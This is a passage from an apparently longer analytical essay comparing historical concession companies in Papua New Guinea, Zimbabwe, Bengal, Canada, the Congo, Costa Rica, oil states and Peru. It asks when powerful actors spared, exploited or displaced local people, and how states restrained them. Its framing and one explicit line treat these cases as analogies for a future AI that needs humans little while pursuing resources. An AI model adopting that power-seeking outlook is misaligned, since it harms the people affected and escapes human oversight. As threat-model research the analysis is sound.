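When the government approved the mine in 1980, it expected the company to store most of the waste rock in stable dumps and to hold the tailings, the finely ground rock left over after processing, behind a dam. But the site gets more than 10 meters of rain a year and has frequent earthquakes, and in early 1984 a landslide destroyed the dam's foundations. To keep production on schedule, the company proposed temporarily releasing most of the tailings into the Ok Tedi River, and the government agreed. The government later let the company postpone a permanent dam, and eventually both the government and the shareholders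 decided that any large dam there might collapse. The company therefore kept putting its waste into the river's headwaters.

The waste raised the riverbed, by 5 to 6 meters in some places upstream. This left less room in the channel, so the river flooded the forest more often and left up to a meter of sediment. Waterlogged soil holds little oxygen, so tree roots suffocated and the trees died, which is called dieback. Dieback affected about 18 km² of forest in 1992 and about 480 km² in 2000. The company's own risk assessment estimated that it could eventually affect between 1,278 and 2,725 km², and would continue for some time even if the mine closed immediately. GRID-Arendal's *Ore production and waste generation at Ok Tedi Mine* puts the observed dieback at about 1,300 km².

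The mine itself is much smaller. Ok Tedi Mining's *Annual Review 2023* lists 2,787 hectares (about 28 km²) of disturbed land across all its operational areas. By these figures, the dieback is more than forty times as large as the disturbed area and over a thousand times as large as the ore body. According to UNEP/GRID-Geneva's *OK Tedi Mine*, waste has spread more than 1,000 km down the Ok Tedi and Fly rivers.

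In 1980, about 73,500 people lived in the area these rivers drain. Fish catches in the Ok Tedi later fell by 90%, and floods damaged gardens, so villagers had to fish elsewhere and plant farther from the river. The mine also brought jobs, clinics and money. BHP, the Australian company that owned most of it, reported that infant mortality in the communities studied had fallen from around 27% to less than 2%.

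In 1992, 30,000 landowners turned to an Australian law firm. BHP settled out of court in 1996, but landowners sued again in 2000 because the Ok Tedi mine was still dumping waste into the river. BHP then proposed closing the mine early. The government refused, since the mine brought in about 18% of the country's foreign exchange, and BHP pulled out instead. The mine is still operating, and in 2023 it disposed of 82 million tonnes of waste rock and tailings in the river system. Ok Tedi Mining has approval in principle to continue until 2050, but its *Ok Tedi Advances Major Tailings Storage Facility Project* describes plans to store tailings instead of releasing them into the river.

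The river was a resource in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's broad sense, because it carried off waste that the company would otherwise have had to store. The company therefore had a use for the floodplain even though there was no ore under it. It was sending its waste to the villages downstream, although a map of the mine would show them as places it had skipped.

Ok Tedi is an extreme case, since few mines empty their waste into a river, and BHP has promised not to do so at any new project. But damage often spreads beyond the mine even without such a disaster. Xu and colleagues cite research in tropical regions that found mining's indirect effects on forests were up to 28 times as large as its direct ones. If footprints include ruined land, the satellite estimates are too low, possibly by a lot.

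### The Rudd Concession

None of this involves a company setting out to take over a country, but one concession in southern Africa led to a takeover within five years.

In the 1880s King Lobengula ruled the Ndebele, in what is now western Zimbabwe, and claimed authority over Mashonaland to the east, where most people were Shona. European fortune hunters kept asking him for permission to look for gold. In October 1888 he signed an agreement with Charles Rudd and two partners, who were acting for Cecil Rhodes, a diamond magnate and politician in the Cape Colony.

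Under the full text at South African History Online, Lobengula was to receive £100 a month, 1,000 rifles with 100,000 cartridges, and either an armed steamboat on the Zambezi or £500. In return he granted Rudd's group all the metals and minerals in his territories, with "full power to do all things that they may deem necessary" to extract them. He gave them no farmland and no authority over his people, but they could keep out anyone else who wanted land or minerals, and he promised to make no further grants without their consent.

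According to Zimbabwe Field Guide, Rudd also promised verbally that he would bring no more than ten white men to work in the country, that they would not dig near towns, and that they would obey the king's laws. If he had kept these promises, the mining operation would have been very small.

The British government did not get involved at first. In December 1888, according to Hansard, a minister told Parliament that Lobengula was "an independent King" and that Britain's High Commissioner had no power to sanction his concessions. The following March, after a member pointed out that the territory was as large as France, another minister confirmed that the grant covered only mining. Lobengula, who had by then heard rumors that he had sold his country, sent envoys to Queen Victoria and tried without success to have the concession declared invalid.

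Rhodes had meanwhile agreed to join forces with a rival group of investors in London. According to Military Wiki, their plan attracted so much political and popular support that the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, approved a royal charter, which the Crown granted in October 1889. The charter let the new British South Africa Company keep a police force and exercise powers of government that it obtained from African rulers. The Rudd Concession contained no such powers, but it was the main asset Rhodes had to offer when he asked for the charter.

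In 1890 the company sent several hundred settlers and police into Mashonaland by a route that avoided the center of Lobengula's kingdom. It promised the settlers farms, although it had no grant of land. In 1891 it made up for this by buying a concession that Lobengula had given Eduard Lippert, a German businessman, apparently to set him against Rhodes. The company also made treaties with other rulers. In one, which appears in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Mufambo Basukos Concession 1890*, a ruler named Umtasa gave the company perpetual rights to minerals and public works throughout his territory.

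Mashonaland had much less gold than Rhodes and his investors had hoped. In July 1893 Ndebele warriors raided Shona villages near the settlement of Fort Victoria, and Leander Starr Jameson, who ran the territory for the company, decided on war. He promised each volunteer a farm of about 6,000 acres in Lobengula's country, gold claims and a share of the captured cattle. The company's men killed large numbers of Ndebele in two battles using Maxim guns, an early kind of machine gun, and lost very few men themselves. They reached Lobengula's capital, Bulawayo, in early November. The king fled and died within months, and the company took over his kingdom.

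All three of the things that might have restrained the company had changed by then:

- **The home state's consent.** In 1888 British officials treated Lobengula as the ruler of an independent country. A year later the Crown chartered a company to operate there.
- **The military balance.** Lobengula's army could easily have killed Rudd's small party in 1888. By 1893 it faced an armed force with machine guns. Such guns already existed in 1888, but Rhodes had no army in the country to use them.
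- **The expected gain.** Rudd asked for minerals, which Rhodes's men could have dug up while the Ndebele went on farming and herding around them. When the gold disappointed, farms and cattle became the prize, and the Ndebele were already using both.

Judging by the order of events, the charter was probably the most important change, because it helped Rhodes raise money and gave him official backing to arm and pay men. The text of the Rudd Concession did not change, but its limits did not protect Lobengula once he could no longer enforce them.

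### From trading posts to taxes in Bengal

The East India Company took much longer. From the early seventeenth century it ran warehouses and a few forts on the coasts of India, with the permission of the Mughal emperors or local rulers. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire to get better terms, lost, and had to ask for pardon and pay a fine before it could trade again. It already wanted more than trading posts but was too weak to take it, and for decades afterward it mostly kept to trade.

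By the middle of the eighteenth century the Mughal Empire had broken up into rival states, and the company had built an army of mainly Indian soldiers to fight the French. In 1756 the ruler of Bengal captured Calcutta, the company's main post there. Robert Clive retook it, defeated the ruler at Plassey in 1757 with the help of conspirators in his camp, and replaced him with one who suited the company better. After the company won again at Buxar in 1764, the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes from the many millions of people in Bengal and two neighboring provinces.

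The main change was in the military balance. The expected gain also grew, because the company could now buy Indian cloth with Indian taxes instead of shipping silver from Europe. The home state's consent mattered less to the company than it did to Rhodes. The directors often disliked the cost of wars, but a letter to London could take half a year to arrive, so Clive and his colleagues could act before the directors had a chance to object. Parliament soon demanded a share of the money.

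These two companies are famous because they went so far, so we can't judge from them how often a concession grew into a government. Firestone never ruled Liberia, and the oil company in Persia did not annex the land around its wells, even after the British government acquired more than half of its voting rights in 1914. Some grazing and phosphate companies used up nearly all of a place's land without governing it. In Bengal, the East India Company took control of a large territory but did not want to empty it, because most of its new revenue came from land that Bengali farmers worked.

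## Did needing local workers and food protect the people nearby?

The East India Company left Bengal's farmers where they were because it depended on their taxes. Many other companies needed local people as laborers, hunters or suppliers of food. This dependence may be the simplest explanation for why so many people survived beside a concession, since a company loses money if the neighbors it needs die or leave.

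### Beaver and wheat

The Hudson's Bay Company is probably the best case for this idea. In 1670 King Charles II of England made it the owner, on paper, of all the land whose rivers drain into Hudson Bay, about 3.9 million km², most of it in present-day Canada. For most of the next hundred years it used hardly any of this land. Its men lived in a few trading posts on the shore of the bay and waited for Indigenous people, many of them Cree, to bring beaver pelts downriver by canoe.

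The company could not have replaced these people at any reasonable cost. They did the trapping and transport, and hunters who lived near the posts supplied much of the traders' winter meat. When the company later moved inland, its boat crews lived on pemmican, a mixture of dried bison meat and fat made by Plains peoples and the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent. Trappers could also bargain, because French traders and later the North West Company of Montreal wanted the same pelts.

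This dependence did some good. When smallpox spread across the northern plains in 1837–38, company traders vaccinated many of the people they dealt with, while the Mandan, farther south on the Missouri River, lost most of their population. But the company also sold alcohol, and after it absorbed the North West Company in 1821, it closed posts and cut back on gifts and credit because most trappers now had nowhere else to sell. It protected beaver only where it expected to keep trading. In the Snake River country, which it thought it might lose to the United States, its own trapping parties killed as many beaver as they could so that American trappers would have no reason to come.

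The fur trade needed trappers living in the forest, but farmers had no use for hunters on the land they farmed. In 1811 the Hudson's Bay Company granted about 300,000 km² around the Red River to Lord Selkirk, a Scottish earl who wanted to settle farmers there. Three years later the colony's governor banned the export of pemmican to keep food for the settlers, which threatened the livelihood of the Métis who sold it. In 1816 a fight at Seven Oaks killed 21 people on the colony's side and one on the Métis side.

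The larger change came in 1870, when the company transferred its whole territory to Canada for £300,000. The company kept a claim to one twentieth of the fertile land, which it could sell to settlers. Between 1871 and 1877 the Canadian government signed seven treaties with First Nations, mostly on the prairies. Officials held that the First Nations had surrendered the land in return for reserves and annual payments, while many First Nations understood the treaties as agreements to share the land. The bison herds had collapsed by about 1880, and officials then withheld food from hungry people to make them move onto reserves. Many died of hunger and tuberculosis.

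Much of the northern forest was too cold for wheat, and Cree families kept trapping on the same land there well into the twentieth century. The need for trappers had helped protect people in both the forest and the prairies, but it stopped mattering on the prairies once farmland was worth more than furs.

### Rubber in the Congo

The prairie case is about need coming to an end. In the Congo, companies treated people far worse while they still needed them.

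King Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. In 1892 he gave two companies in which he was a majority shareholder, Abir and Anversoise, the exclusive right to collect rubber in two northern river basins. The rubber came from wild vines scattered through the forest. Collecting it took little equipment or training but a lot of labor, so the companies' output depended on how many people they could put to work.

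In *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, Lowes and Montero (2021) describe how the companies got that labor. Agents counted the men in each village and taxed each man about 4 kg of dried rubber every two weeks. Villages also had to feed the company posts. As the nearest vines ran out, men had to go farther, and in one area they spent about ten days of every fourteen in the forest.

Armed sentries enforced the quotas. The companies usually recruited them from other regions so they would be more willing to hurt the villagers. The sentries whipped, imprisoned or killed men who fell short, and held their relatives hostage. Soldiers had to turn in a human hand for every bullet they used, to prove they had not wasted it. In July 1902 the companies' men were holding 44 chiefs in the villages around a single post.

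Men collecting rubber could not tend their fields, so villages went hungry and disease spread more easily. Historians have estimated that 10 million people, about half the population, died in the Congo between 1880 and 1920. That estimate covers the whole country, not just these two concessions, and is uncertain because nobody had counted the population beforehand.

To measure the lasting damage, Lowes and Montero used a natural experiment, in which chance or an arbitrary decision puts similar people in different conditions. Europeans had mapped little of the region in 1892, so the contracts defined the concessions by river basins. Villages just inside and just outside the borders were alike in elevation, rainfall, soil and suitability for malaria. As far as patchy records show, they had also been alike in population density and exposure to the Atlantic slave trade.

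Lowes and Montero used household surveys from 2007 and 2014, covering about 4,300 people within 100 km of the concessions' borders, to estimate how much outcomes changed at the border. People just inside the former concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, in a sample that averaged about five years. They were also 15 percentage points less likely to be able to read and about 26% less wealthy, judging by what their households owned. Women and children were also shorter for their age. Among people within about 60 km of the borders, the gap in schooling was larger, at 1.8 years.

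The companies left in 1906, when the vines were nearly exhausted and criticism was growing in Europe, although *After Red Rubber* documents further concession violence in one district after Belgium took over in 1908. Lowes and Montero think the companies' fourteen years had lasting effects partly through local government, because the companies had killed or replaced chiefs who refused to enforce the quotas. In 2015 they surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town near the Anversoise border, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs of villages inside the old concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to be elected, and they took responsibility for fewer services, such as maintaining roads and schools. But people from those villages trusted others more, perhaps because their grandparents had to rely on one another.

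The comparison shows only the extra harm from being inside a concession, because people outside the borders also lived under Leopold's rule. It also can't show how many people died. Some of the more able villagers may have fled across the border, though Lowes and Montero calculate that a great many would have had to do so to explain the whole gap.

### Bananas in Costa Rica

The United Fruit Company, an American banana firm notorious for its power over Central American governments, also needed many workers. It held about 9% of Costa Rica's territory and operated there from 1899 to 1984. A typical 324-hectare farm needed about 150 workers year-round.

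Méndez and Van Patten (2022), in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, studied its legacy with much the same method. A 1904 law settled a dispute over part of the company's boundary near the Caribbean coast. The new line roughly followed a river but bent around existing plots, because breaking them up would have been expensive. The law also barred the company from buying back the land it had lost, so the line did not move. The land within 5 km on either side is similar in elevation, slope and temperature.

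In an earlier draft of the study, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2020) compared 8,786 households near this line in four censuses from 1973 to 2011. They counted a household as poor if it fell short on housing, sanitation, schooling or the means to support itself. In the whole sample, 48% of households were poor, but households on former company land were 12.4 percentage points less likely to be poor than those on the other side. When the economists repeated the comparison with the line moved 2 km in either direction, the difference disappeared, which suggests that the real line mattered.

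The *Supplement to "Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development"* (2022) extends the comparison to 13,850 households along every stretch of border with matching terrain. The gap in this larger sample is 10.3 points. It was 10.2 points in 1973 and still 9.5 in 2011, 27 years after the company left. In the smaller sample, the gap shrank faster, by just over half in relative terms.

The most likely reason for the gap is that the company built hospitals, schools, sewers and housing for its workers. By 1955 it had built 62 primary schools in Costa Rica, and between 1947 and 1963 it spent an average of 23% more per pupil than the government.

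The banana company provided medical care because its managers had learned that they could not keep a large workforce in the lowlands without it. Around 5,000 workers had died building the railroad that gave rise to the banana business. In the early 1920s, a superintendent in one division estimated that workers stayed less than two months on average, because they could earn good money picking coffee in the highlands. The company's 1925 medical report recommended gardens, schools and entertainment for workers' families, and argued that the company must "take an interest in our people" if it wanted to keep them.

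These benefits went mainly to employees and their families, who had to live on the plantations. Company doctors wanted to stop workers from visiting nearby villages, for fear of disease. Hardly anyone had lived in the area before. The 1864 census counted 545 people on the whole Caribbean coast. So the study shows how United Fruit treated workers it had to attract, but gives little evidence of how it would have treated a large population already living on the land.

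| | Abir and Anversoise | United Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Years of operation | 1892–1906 | 1899–1984 |
| What it needed people for | Gathering wild rubber, feeding company posts | Growing and shipping bananas |
| Main sample | About 4,300 people within 100 km of the borders | 8,786 households within 5 km of the border |
| Difference inside the border | 1.4 fewer years of schooling, 26% less wealth | 12.4 points less likely to be poor |

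### Whether people could leave

All three companies depended on local labor, but Abir and Anversoise took hostages, while United Fruit built schools. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten think the main difference is that Costa Rican workers could leave.

A simple calculation shows why this might matter. Suppose a worker could earn *w* somewhere else. A company that relies on willing workers has to offer about *w*, whether in wages or in housing and schools. A company that relies on force has to pay *f* for whatever food and shelter it must provide, and *g* for guards to stop the worker from leaving. Force is cheaper when

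*f* + *g* < *w*.

The value of what workers produce limits how much a company will spend on them, but it doesn't determine whether paying them is cheaper than imprisoning them. A company that desperately needs workers may still find it cheaper to imprison them.

In the Congo, *f* was close to zero because villagers fed both themselves and the sentries. Leopold's army kept *g* low by backing up the companies' men. The companies also used their lists of villagers to keep people in place, and held chiefs responsible when men who had moved away missed their quotas. Anyone who wanted to escape by river had to use the companies' transport routes.

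In Costa Rica, *g* would have been high because powerful coffee growers wanted workers to be free to come for the harvest, and politicians competed for banana workers' support. Unions are a less likely explanation for the company's spending, which rose in the mid-1920s, long before its workers had an effective union. In Colombia, where the same company also grew bananas, the armed forces kept workers from forming unions and from leaving the plantations. In 1928, Colombian soldiers fired on a crowd of striking banana workers in the town of Ciénaga.

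Better wages elsewhere help workers only if the company can't stop them from leaving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker could earn 5 in coffee. If forcing the worker to stay would cost the company 7, it pays a wage of 5 instead, and has to pay 6 if coffee wages rise to 6. But if force costs only 3, the company uses force at either coffee wage, and the higher wage only gives it more reason to do so.

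Some evidence from within Costa Rica supports this explanation. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten used the suitability of surrounding land for coffee to estimate what banana workers in each district could have earned elsewhere in 1973. Where they could have earned more, fewer households were poor in 2000 and 2011. The economists call this a "heroic calculation" and treat it as suggestive.

Afro–Costa Ricans provide another comparison because the authorities had kept them from moving to the Pacific coast. In the 2000 and 2011 censuses, households on former company land had about 0.21 fewer unmet basic needs than their neighbors outside. Méndez and Van Patten report in the supplement that the advantage was only about 0.04 for households with a Black member. This fits the theory, although other kinds of discrimination could have had the same effect.

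Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten also built a model of the Costa Rican economy. In the model, the company raised the country's welfare by 2.9%, but it would have lowered welfare by 6% if workers had been half as mobile. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the change from a gain to a loss is notable because the company is equally selfish in both cases.

Workers' freedom to leave is probably only part of the explanation. Rubber companies were stripping wild vines that would not grow back quickly, and they would soon face competition from plantations in other countries, so they had little reason to care whether a villager would be fit to work in ten years. In Thompson's terms, sparing people would have earned them little later. Bananas needed railroads, drained land and a steady workforce, so United Fruit had more reason to think ahead. Lowes and Montero put more weight on this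 difference in investment, but three companies in two countries are too few to separate its effect from that of workers' freedom to leave.

A general need for labor also doesn't protect each worker. The East India Company needed farmers in Bengal, but it didn't need every one of them to survive. It went on collecting taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people and by some estimates as many as ten million.

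### When companies needed fewer people

Since the middle of the twentieth century, much extraction has needed far less local labor. If companies had left people in place because they needed them, this change should have made people living nearby less safe.

The Zambian Copperbelt shows how much local people could gain when mining companies needed their labor. Its company towns for about a hundred thousand workers had cinemas and sports clubs, and the companies ran classes to train miners' wives as housewives and mothers. As Ferguson recounts, Zambia took a 51% share of the mines in 1969, urban wages rose sharply, and educated Zambians moved into management. But the industry began to decline in the mid-1970s, and supporters of privatization came to describe the high wages and social services as inefficiencies.

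Offshore oil in Angola never required anything like those towns. In the early 2000s Angola produced about a million barrels a day, which earned the government roughly $5 billion a year. The industry imported nearly all of its equipment and employed very few Angolans. Skilled foreign crews came on short contracts and stayed in a gated compound in Cabinda, which was still surrounded by land mines from the civil war. Helicopters flew them from the airport over the town to the compound. Most Angolans were extremely poor, and the country ranked 161st of 173 on the United Nations' Human Development Index.

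In Equatorial Guinea, the separation looked even more complete. *Walls and white elephants* (Appel, 2012) describes oil compounds next to the capital, Malabo, where Appel did 14 months of fieldwork. The largest could generate enough electricity for the entire country of about 600,000 people. The companies shipped in food from Europe and the United States for their foreign staff, ran their own sewers, and had almost eliminated malaria inside the walls. Outside, people lived with power cuts, malaria and typhoid, and had no drinkable running water at home.

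The oil companies in Equatorial Guinea paid for some health and education programs, but they did not need healthy Equatoguineans in the way that United Fruit needed healthy banana workers. One manager's wife told Appel that when the government asked her husband to build a hospital, he replied, "I produce oil and gas. I don't build hospitals." United Fruit had three hospitals in Costa Rica by 1942.

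Even so, local people, who could not live in the compounds, came in every day as maids, guards, gardeners and secretaries. The companies also depended on contracts with the government, and their payments helped keep the president in power. Appel argues that the companies worked hard to look detached from a country in which they were deeply involved. The labor they did need came from all over the world. According to a review in *Society and Space* of her later book, *The Licit Life of Capitalism* (2019), they set pay by workers' nationality rather than by the cost of living where the workers lived.

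### Restraint without need

Abir and Anversoise needed the labor of nearly every man in their concessions, yet they starved and killed many of the people they depended on. So being useful to a powerful company does not reliably protect people. It can even be the reason for the violence, since companies take hostages to get something from a village.

The oil companies needed few of the people around them, yet they mostly did not drive those people away. War displaced a great many Angolans, and oil money helped pay for the war, but the offshore companies had no use for the land those people left. The oil companies' record is better evidence for the leave-alone scenario than anything in the fur trade, because dependence on local labor can't explain why they mostly left people in place. An AI with machines to do its work might need people even less than an oil company does.

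The exceptions were people living on land that someone wanted for the oil business. Appel reports that building the compounds in Equatorial Guinea forced many residents off their land, and in Sudan paramilitaries emptied whole areas for oil concessions. Most residents of Malabo lived on land the companies didn't want, because the oil lay under the sea. Clearing the rest of the city would have cost money and gained the companies nothing.

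Location can't be the whole explanation either, because an oil company might have gained by seizing a port or refusing to pay for its oil. The companies in Equatorial Guinea could do without local food and most local labor, but they still needed a government to grant them the oil and recognize their right to sell it.

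## How did states protect and restrain concession companies?

A government that grants a company the right to oil can also withdraw it. So companies that hardly needed local people may have kept to their sites because they needed a state's permission or feared its reaction.

### What companies got from governments

The oil companies in Equatorial Guinea work under production sharing contracts. Under these contracts, the state normally keeps ownership of the oil in the ground, and the company pays for exploration and drilling. The company takes some of the oil to cover its costs, and the two sides divide the rest. The contract also keeps rivals out of the area, as the Rudd Concession did for Rhodes's group. Appel writes that the government also let the companies import equipment duty-free and run their own ports and telephone systems.

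The companies also got informal favors. One firm's country manager told Appel that renting a drilling rig cost $700,000 a day, so when customs or immigration officials held something up, the firm made a few phone calls to resolve it. Oil and gas brought in 98% of the government's revenue in 2008. President Obiang owned the land under one compound and at first collected the rent himself. An American congressional investigation in 2004 found that oil companies had made large payments into the offshore accounts of powerful Equatoguineans. A local lawyer described an exchange in which Obiang left the companies alone and they protected his regime.

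A government that depends on a company's payments has little reason to restrain it. The company still needs the government, because foreign banks, courts and buyers treat the government's signature as proof of who owns the oil. That signature can be valuable even if the government controls little of its territory. Ferguson notes that Sudan's economy grew by 8.1% a year in the 1990s, during one of the most brutal wars of the time.

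Companies can replace a state's soldiers more easily than its legal permission to operate. Malongo, the compound for foreign oil workers in Cabinda, was ringed with land mines. During Angola's civil war, Cuban troops who had come to support the Marxist government also helped guard the American-run oil installations there, even though the United States was arming the rebels. The government needed the oil money to fight the war. Elsewhere, companies hired their own guards. Ferguson reports private armies at mineral sites in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and says that mining companies in Africa now routinely provide their own security, much as they provide their own electricity. Even then, a company needs a government that allows private guards or is too weak to object.

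### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon explained in 1971 why a host state often gets stronger after it signs a contract. He called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original deal goes out of date. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain how it works in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*.

At first the company is in the stronger position. It has the money and skills to open a mine and could invest in another country instead, while the host country has nobody else to do the work. The host therefore offers low taxes and other favorable terms. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move a shaft or a refinery abroad, which gives the host leverage over the company. If the mine is unexpectedly profitable, people in the host country see large sums leaving for the company's headquarters and begin to think the deal is unfair. Local firms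 and engineers also learn the business, so the host needs the company less. The host then demands more, from higher taxes to expropriation, in which the state takes over the property.

Suppose a mine will sell $400 million of copper a year and cost $100 million a year to run. Investors will pay to build it only if they expect to receive at least $150 million a year after running costs.

| Millions of dollars a year | Before the company builds | After it has built |
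|---|---|---|
| Sales | 400 | 400 |
| Running costs | 100 | 100 |
| Return needed to keep the company involved | 150 | 0 |
| Most the state can take | 150 | 300 |

If the state asks for more than $150 million before construction, it gets no mine. Once the company has paid for the mine, it does better to keep working than to walk away as long as the state takes less than $300 million. The company's size and the state's army haven't changed, but the state has gained power because the company has put something valuable where the state can seize it.

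### Mexico, Iran and Zambia

By the 1930s, British and American oil companies had wells, pipelines and refineries all over eastern Mexico. In 1937 their workers went on strike, and a labor board awarded them higher pay. The companies refused to comply even after Mexico's Supreme Court upheld the award, and in March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated them. The companies organized a boycott of Mexican oil, and Britain protested so sharply that Mexico broke off diplomatic relations. But the United States accepted Mexico's right to take the oil industry if it paid compensation, partly because President Franklin Roosevelt wanted a friendly neighbor as a world war approached. Mexico kept the oil, and in 1942 a joint commission set the compensation for most of the American companies at about $24 million, far less than they had claimed.

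Iran tried something similar and lost. The shah had canceled D'Arcy's concession in 1932, and the contract that replaced it a year later covered only about a fifth of the old area, though it ran until 1993. The company, by then called Anglo-Iranian, had built the world's largest oil refinery at Abadan. In some years it paid more in tax to Britain than it paid in total to Iran. In 1951 Iran's parliament nationalized the industry, and Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the campaign for nationalization, became prime minister.

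This was what Vernon's model predicts, but the British government owned most of the company and retaliated. It froze Iranian money in London, and the company withdrew its technicians and threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil. When the tanker *Rose Mary* loaded a cargo in 1952, the British forced it into Aden, then a British colony, where a court ruled that the oil belonged to Anglo-Iranian. Iran had the wells and the refinery but could sell hardly any oil. The British government also considered seizing Abadan by force, but President Harry Truman opposed it.

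Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, took a different view, and in August 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped Iranian officers and politicians overthrow Mossadegh. Historians disagree about how much the United States acted for oil and how much out of fear of communism. The next year a group of foreign companies took over running Iran's oil industry. Iran remained the owner on paper and received half the profits. Anglo-Iranian, soon renamed British Petroleum, got only 40% of the group, and American companies got another 40%. So the company's home state overrode the host, but only with the help of a stronger state, whose companies then took a large share.

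Zambia's takeover of its copper mines in 1969 was much calmer. The state had gained bargaining power once the mines were built, and it took a 51% share, which it paid for with bonds. The two companies that had owned the mines kept the other 49% and went on managing them under contract. No foreign government tried to reverse the deal. But after copper prices fell in the mid-1970s, the mines needed new investment that the state couldn't afford. This weakened its bargaining power, and around the end of the century it sold most of the mines back to private companies.

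Many other countries took over foreign companies around this time. According to *The Role of Expropriation* (1981), from the early 1970s some members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, expropriated oil fields outright. More conservative members threatened to do the same but gave the companies a chance to hand over control "voluntarily" first.

Some companies protected themselves with allies. Two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, fared differently when Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971. Kennecott had built a network of partners inside and outside the country, and Eden and colleagues cite a study that found it recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda had no allies in Chile and got nothing at the time. In the 1980s oil companies defeated a Canadian energy program by moving rigs abroad, canceling new investments and enlisting the American government.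 Eden and colleagues also report that most scholars of international business had come to consider Vernon's model outdated, because later studies found that the bargain seldom turned against the company and because governments now compete to attract investors. The model has worked best for mines and oil fields, which companies can't easily move and which matter most for concessions.

A host state can restrain a company completely without protecting the people who live beside it. The governments in these disputes wanted money and control. Papua New Guinea's government owned a stake in the Ok Tedi mine and had the power to close it. It kept the mine open for the revenue while waste continued to kill the forest downstream.

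### The campaign against the Congo Free State

In the Congo Free State, the government and the companies were partners. Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, describes a colonial government that was always short of money. The government claimed all "vacant" land in 1891, including most of the rubber forests, and later leased large parts to companies such as Abir and Anversoise. Leopold owned the colony personally, so neither his administration nor Belgium's parliament could protect the villagers.

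The same land claim provoked the first organized opposition in Europe because it shut other European merchants out of the rubber trade. Roes traces the later humanitarian movement to these merchants' protests. Missionaries reported killings and mutilations. E. D. Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping line, noticed that ships left for the Congo carrying mostly guns and ammunition and came back full of rubber and ivory. He concluded that nobody was paying the people who gathered the rubber.

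In 1903 the House of Commons called for action, and the British consul in the Congo, Roger Casement, traveled upriver to investigate. The government published his report early the next year, and Morel founded the Congo Reform Association soon afterward. Leopold sent a commission, presumably expecting it to clear him, but it confirmed much of what Casement had found. Under pressure from Britain and the United States, Belgium's parliament voted in 1908 to annex the colony. Belgium took over the colony's debts and promised Leopold another 50 million francs in thanks.

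Roes dates the start of the violent rubber system to 1893, so it had lasted about fifteen years by the annexation. It is hard to say how much the campaign shortened it. Abir and Anversoise had left two years before the annexation, when their vines were nearly exhausted, and might have left about then even without the campaign. Belgium gradually reopened the rubber districts to other merchants between 1910 and 1912, but it kept forcing men into the colonial army. Roes points out that the reformers had concentrated on monopolies, forced labor and the money flowing to Europe, and had paid less attention to kinds of violence that were also common in other colonies.

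Nobody knows how many people died before the annexation. *Atrocities in the Congo Free State* gives modern estimates of the fall in population ranging from 1.2 million to 10 million. In *La démographie du Congo sous la colonisation belge*, the demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson worked backward from 1955 population data to 1885. According to the fact-checking site Lenz, this put the population at between 10.5 and 15 million in 1885 and about 10 million in the 1920s, a fall of between half a million and five million, depending on the 1885 figure.

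Even if we knew exactly how far the population fell, we would not know how many people the rubber system killed. Sleeping sickness and smallpox killed many people, some of them because hunger and flight had made them more vulnerable. Other people left, and couples had fewer children. Sanderson's estimate also covers more than a decade of Belgian rule and the influenza epidemic of 1918. But even if the true number of deaths was near the bottom of the range, hundreds of thousands of people had already died by the time of the annexation.

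### The Peruvian Amazon Company

Casement later investigated another rubber company on the Putumayo, a tributary of the Amazon. Both Peru and Colombia claimed the region. Small groups of Colombian traders had settled there in the late nineteenth century and forced the Huitoto and other Indigenous peoples to collect rubber. With no government to settle disputes, the traders raided one another for workers. Julio César Arana, a Peruvian merchant, gradually took over most of their businesses, in Casement's words "sometimes by sale and purchase and sometimes by other means". In 1907 he turned his firm into a London company, later called the Peruvian Amazon Company, with several British directors.

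The company's station managers set rubber quotas and had people who fell short flogged, starved, locked in stocks or killed. The Huitoto may once have numbered 30,000 or more, but they lived in many small groups that often fought one another. According to Casement, probably no Huitoto chief could count on more than 200 men, and they had blowpipes and spears against rifles.

Peru's government was far from the Putumayo. River steamers took two weeks to get there from Iquitos, the nearest large port, which was itself thirty to forty days from Lima. But distance does not fully excuse the government, because it had printed a report of abuses in an official publication. The editor's introduction to *The Putumayo, the Devil's Paradise* (Hardenburg, 1912) quotes the report, in which a Peruvian government engineer protested in February 1905 that white men throughout the forest region hunted Indigenous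 people like animals and sold them. The government also had a reason to tolerate Arana, whose men were driving Colombians out of land that Peru wanted.

Walter Hardenburg, a young American, traveled through the region and took the story to London, where the magazine *Truth* published it in 1909. But according to Taussig's *Culture of Terror—Space of Death* (1984), Hardenburg later told Parliament that he had seen practically none of the crimes himself and had not questioned his witnesses closely. Casement's evidence was much better. He went to the Putumayo in 1910 and interviewed men from Barbados who worked for the company. They were ready to repeat their accusations in front of the people they accused, and some admitted to terrible crimes that they said the company had forced them to commit. Casement also saw scars from whipping on men, women and small children. The company's own representative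 accepted the men's testimony.

Britain could act partly because these Barbadians were British subjects. The company had hired them as laborers from 1904 on, then given them rifles and sent them to capture people and make them work. Some who refused were put in the stocks themselves. *The Rubber Atrocities*, a newspaper article of the time, gives their presence among the victims as the reason for Britain's involvement. The company's London registration was another reason. If Arana had hired only Peruvians and raised his money only in Lima, Britain would have had much weaker grounds for sending a consul, even if he had killed just as many Huitoto.

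Casement's report reached London early in 1911, and Hansard records that Peru soon ordered a judicial commission to the Putumayo. Britain had already cabled the names of the worst offenders to Lima. Peru repeatedly promised to arrest them, but several escaped. After more than a year of this, Britain, with support from the United States, tried to shame Peru into acting by publishing the report in July 1912.

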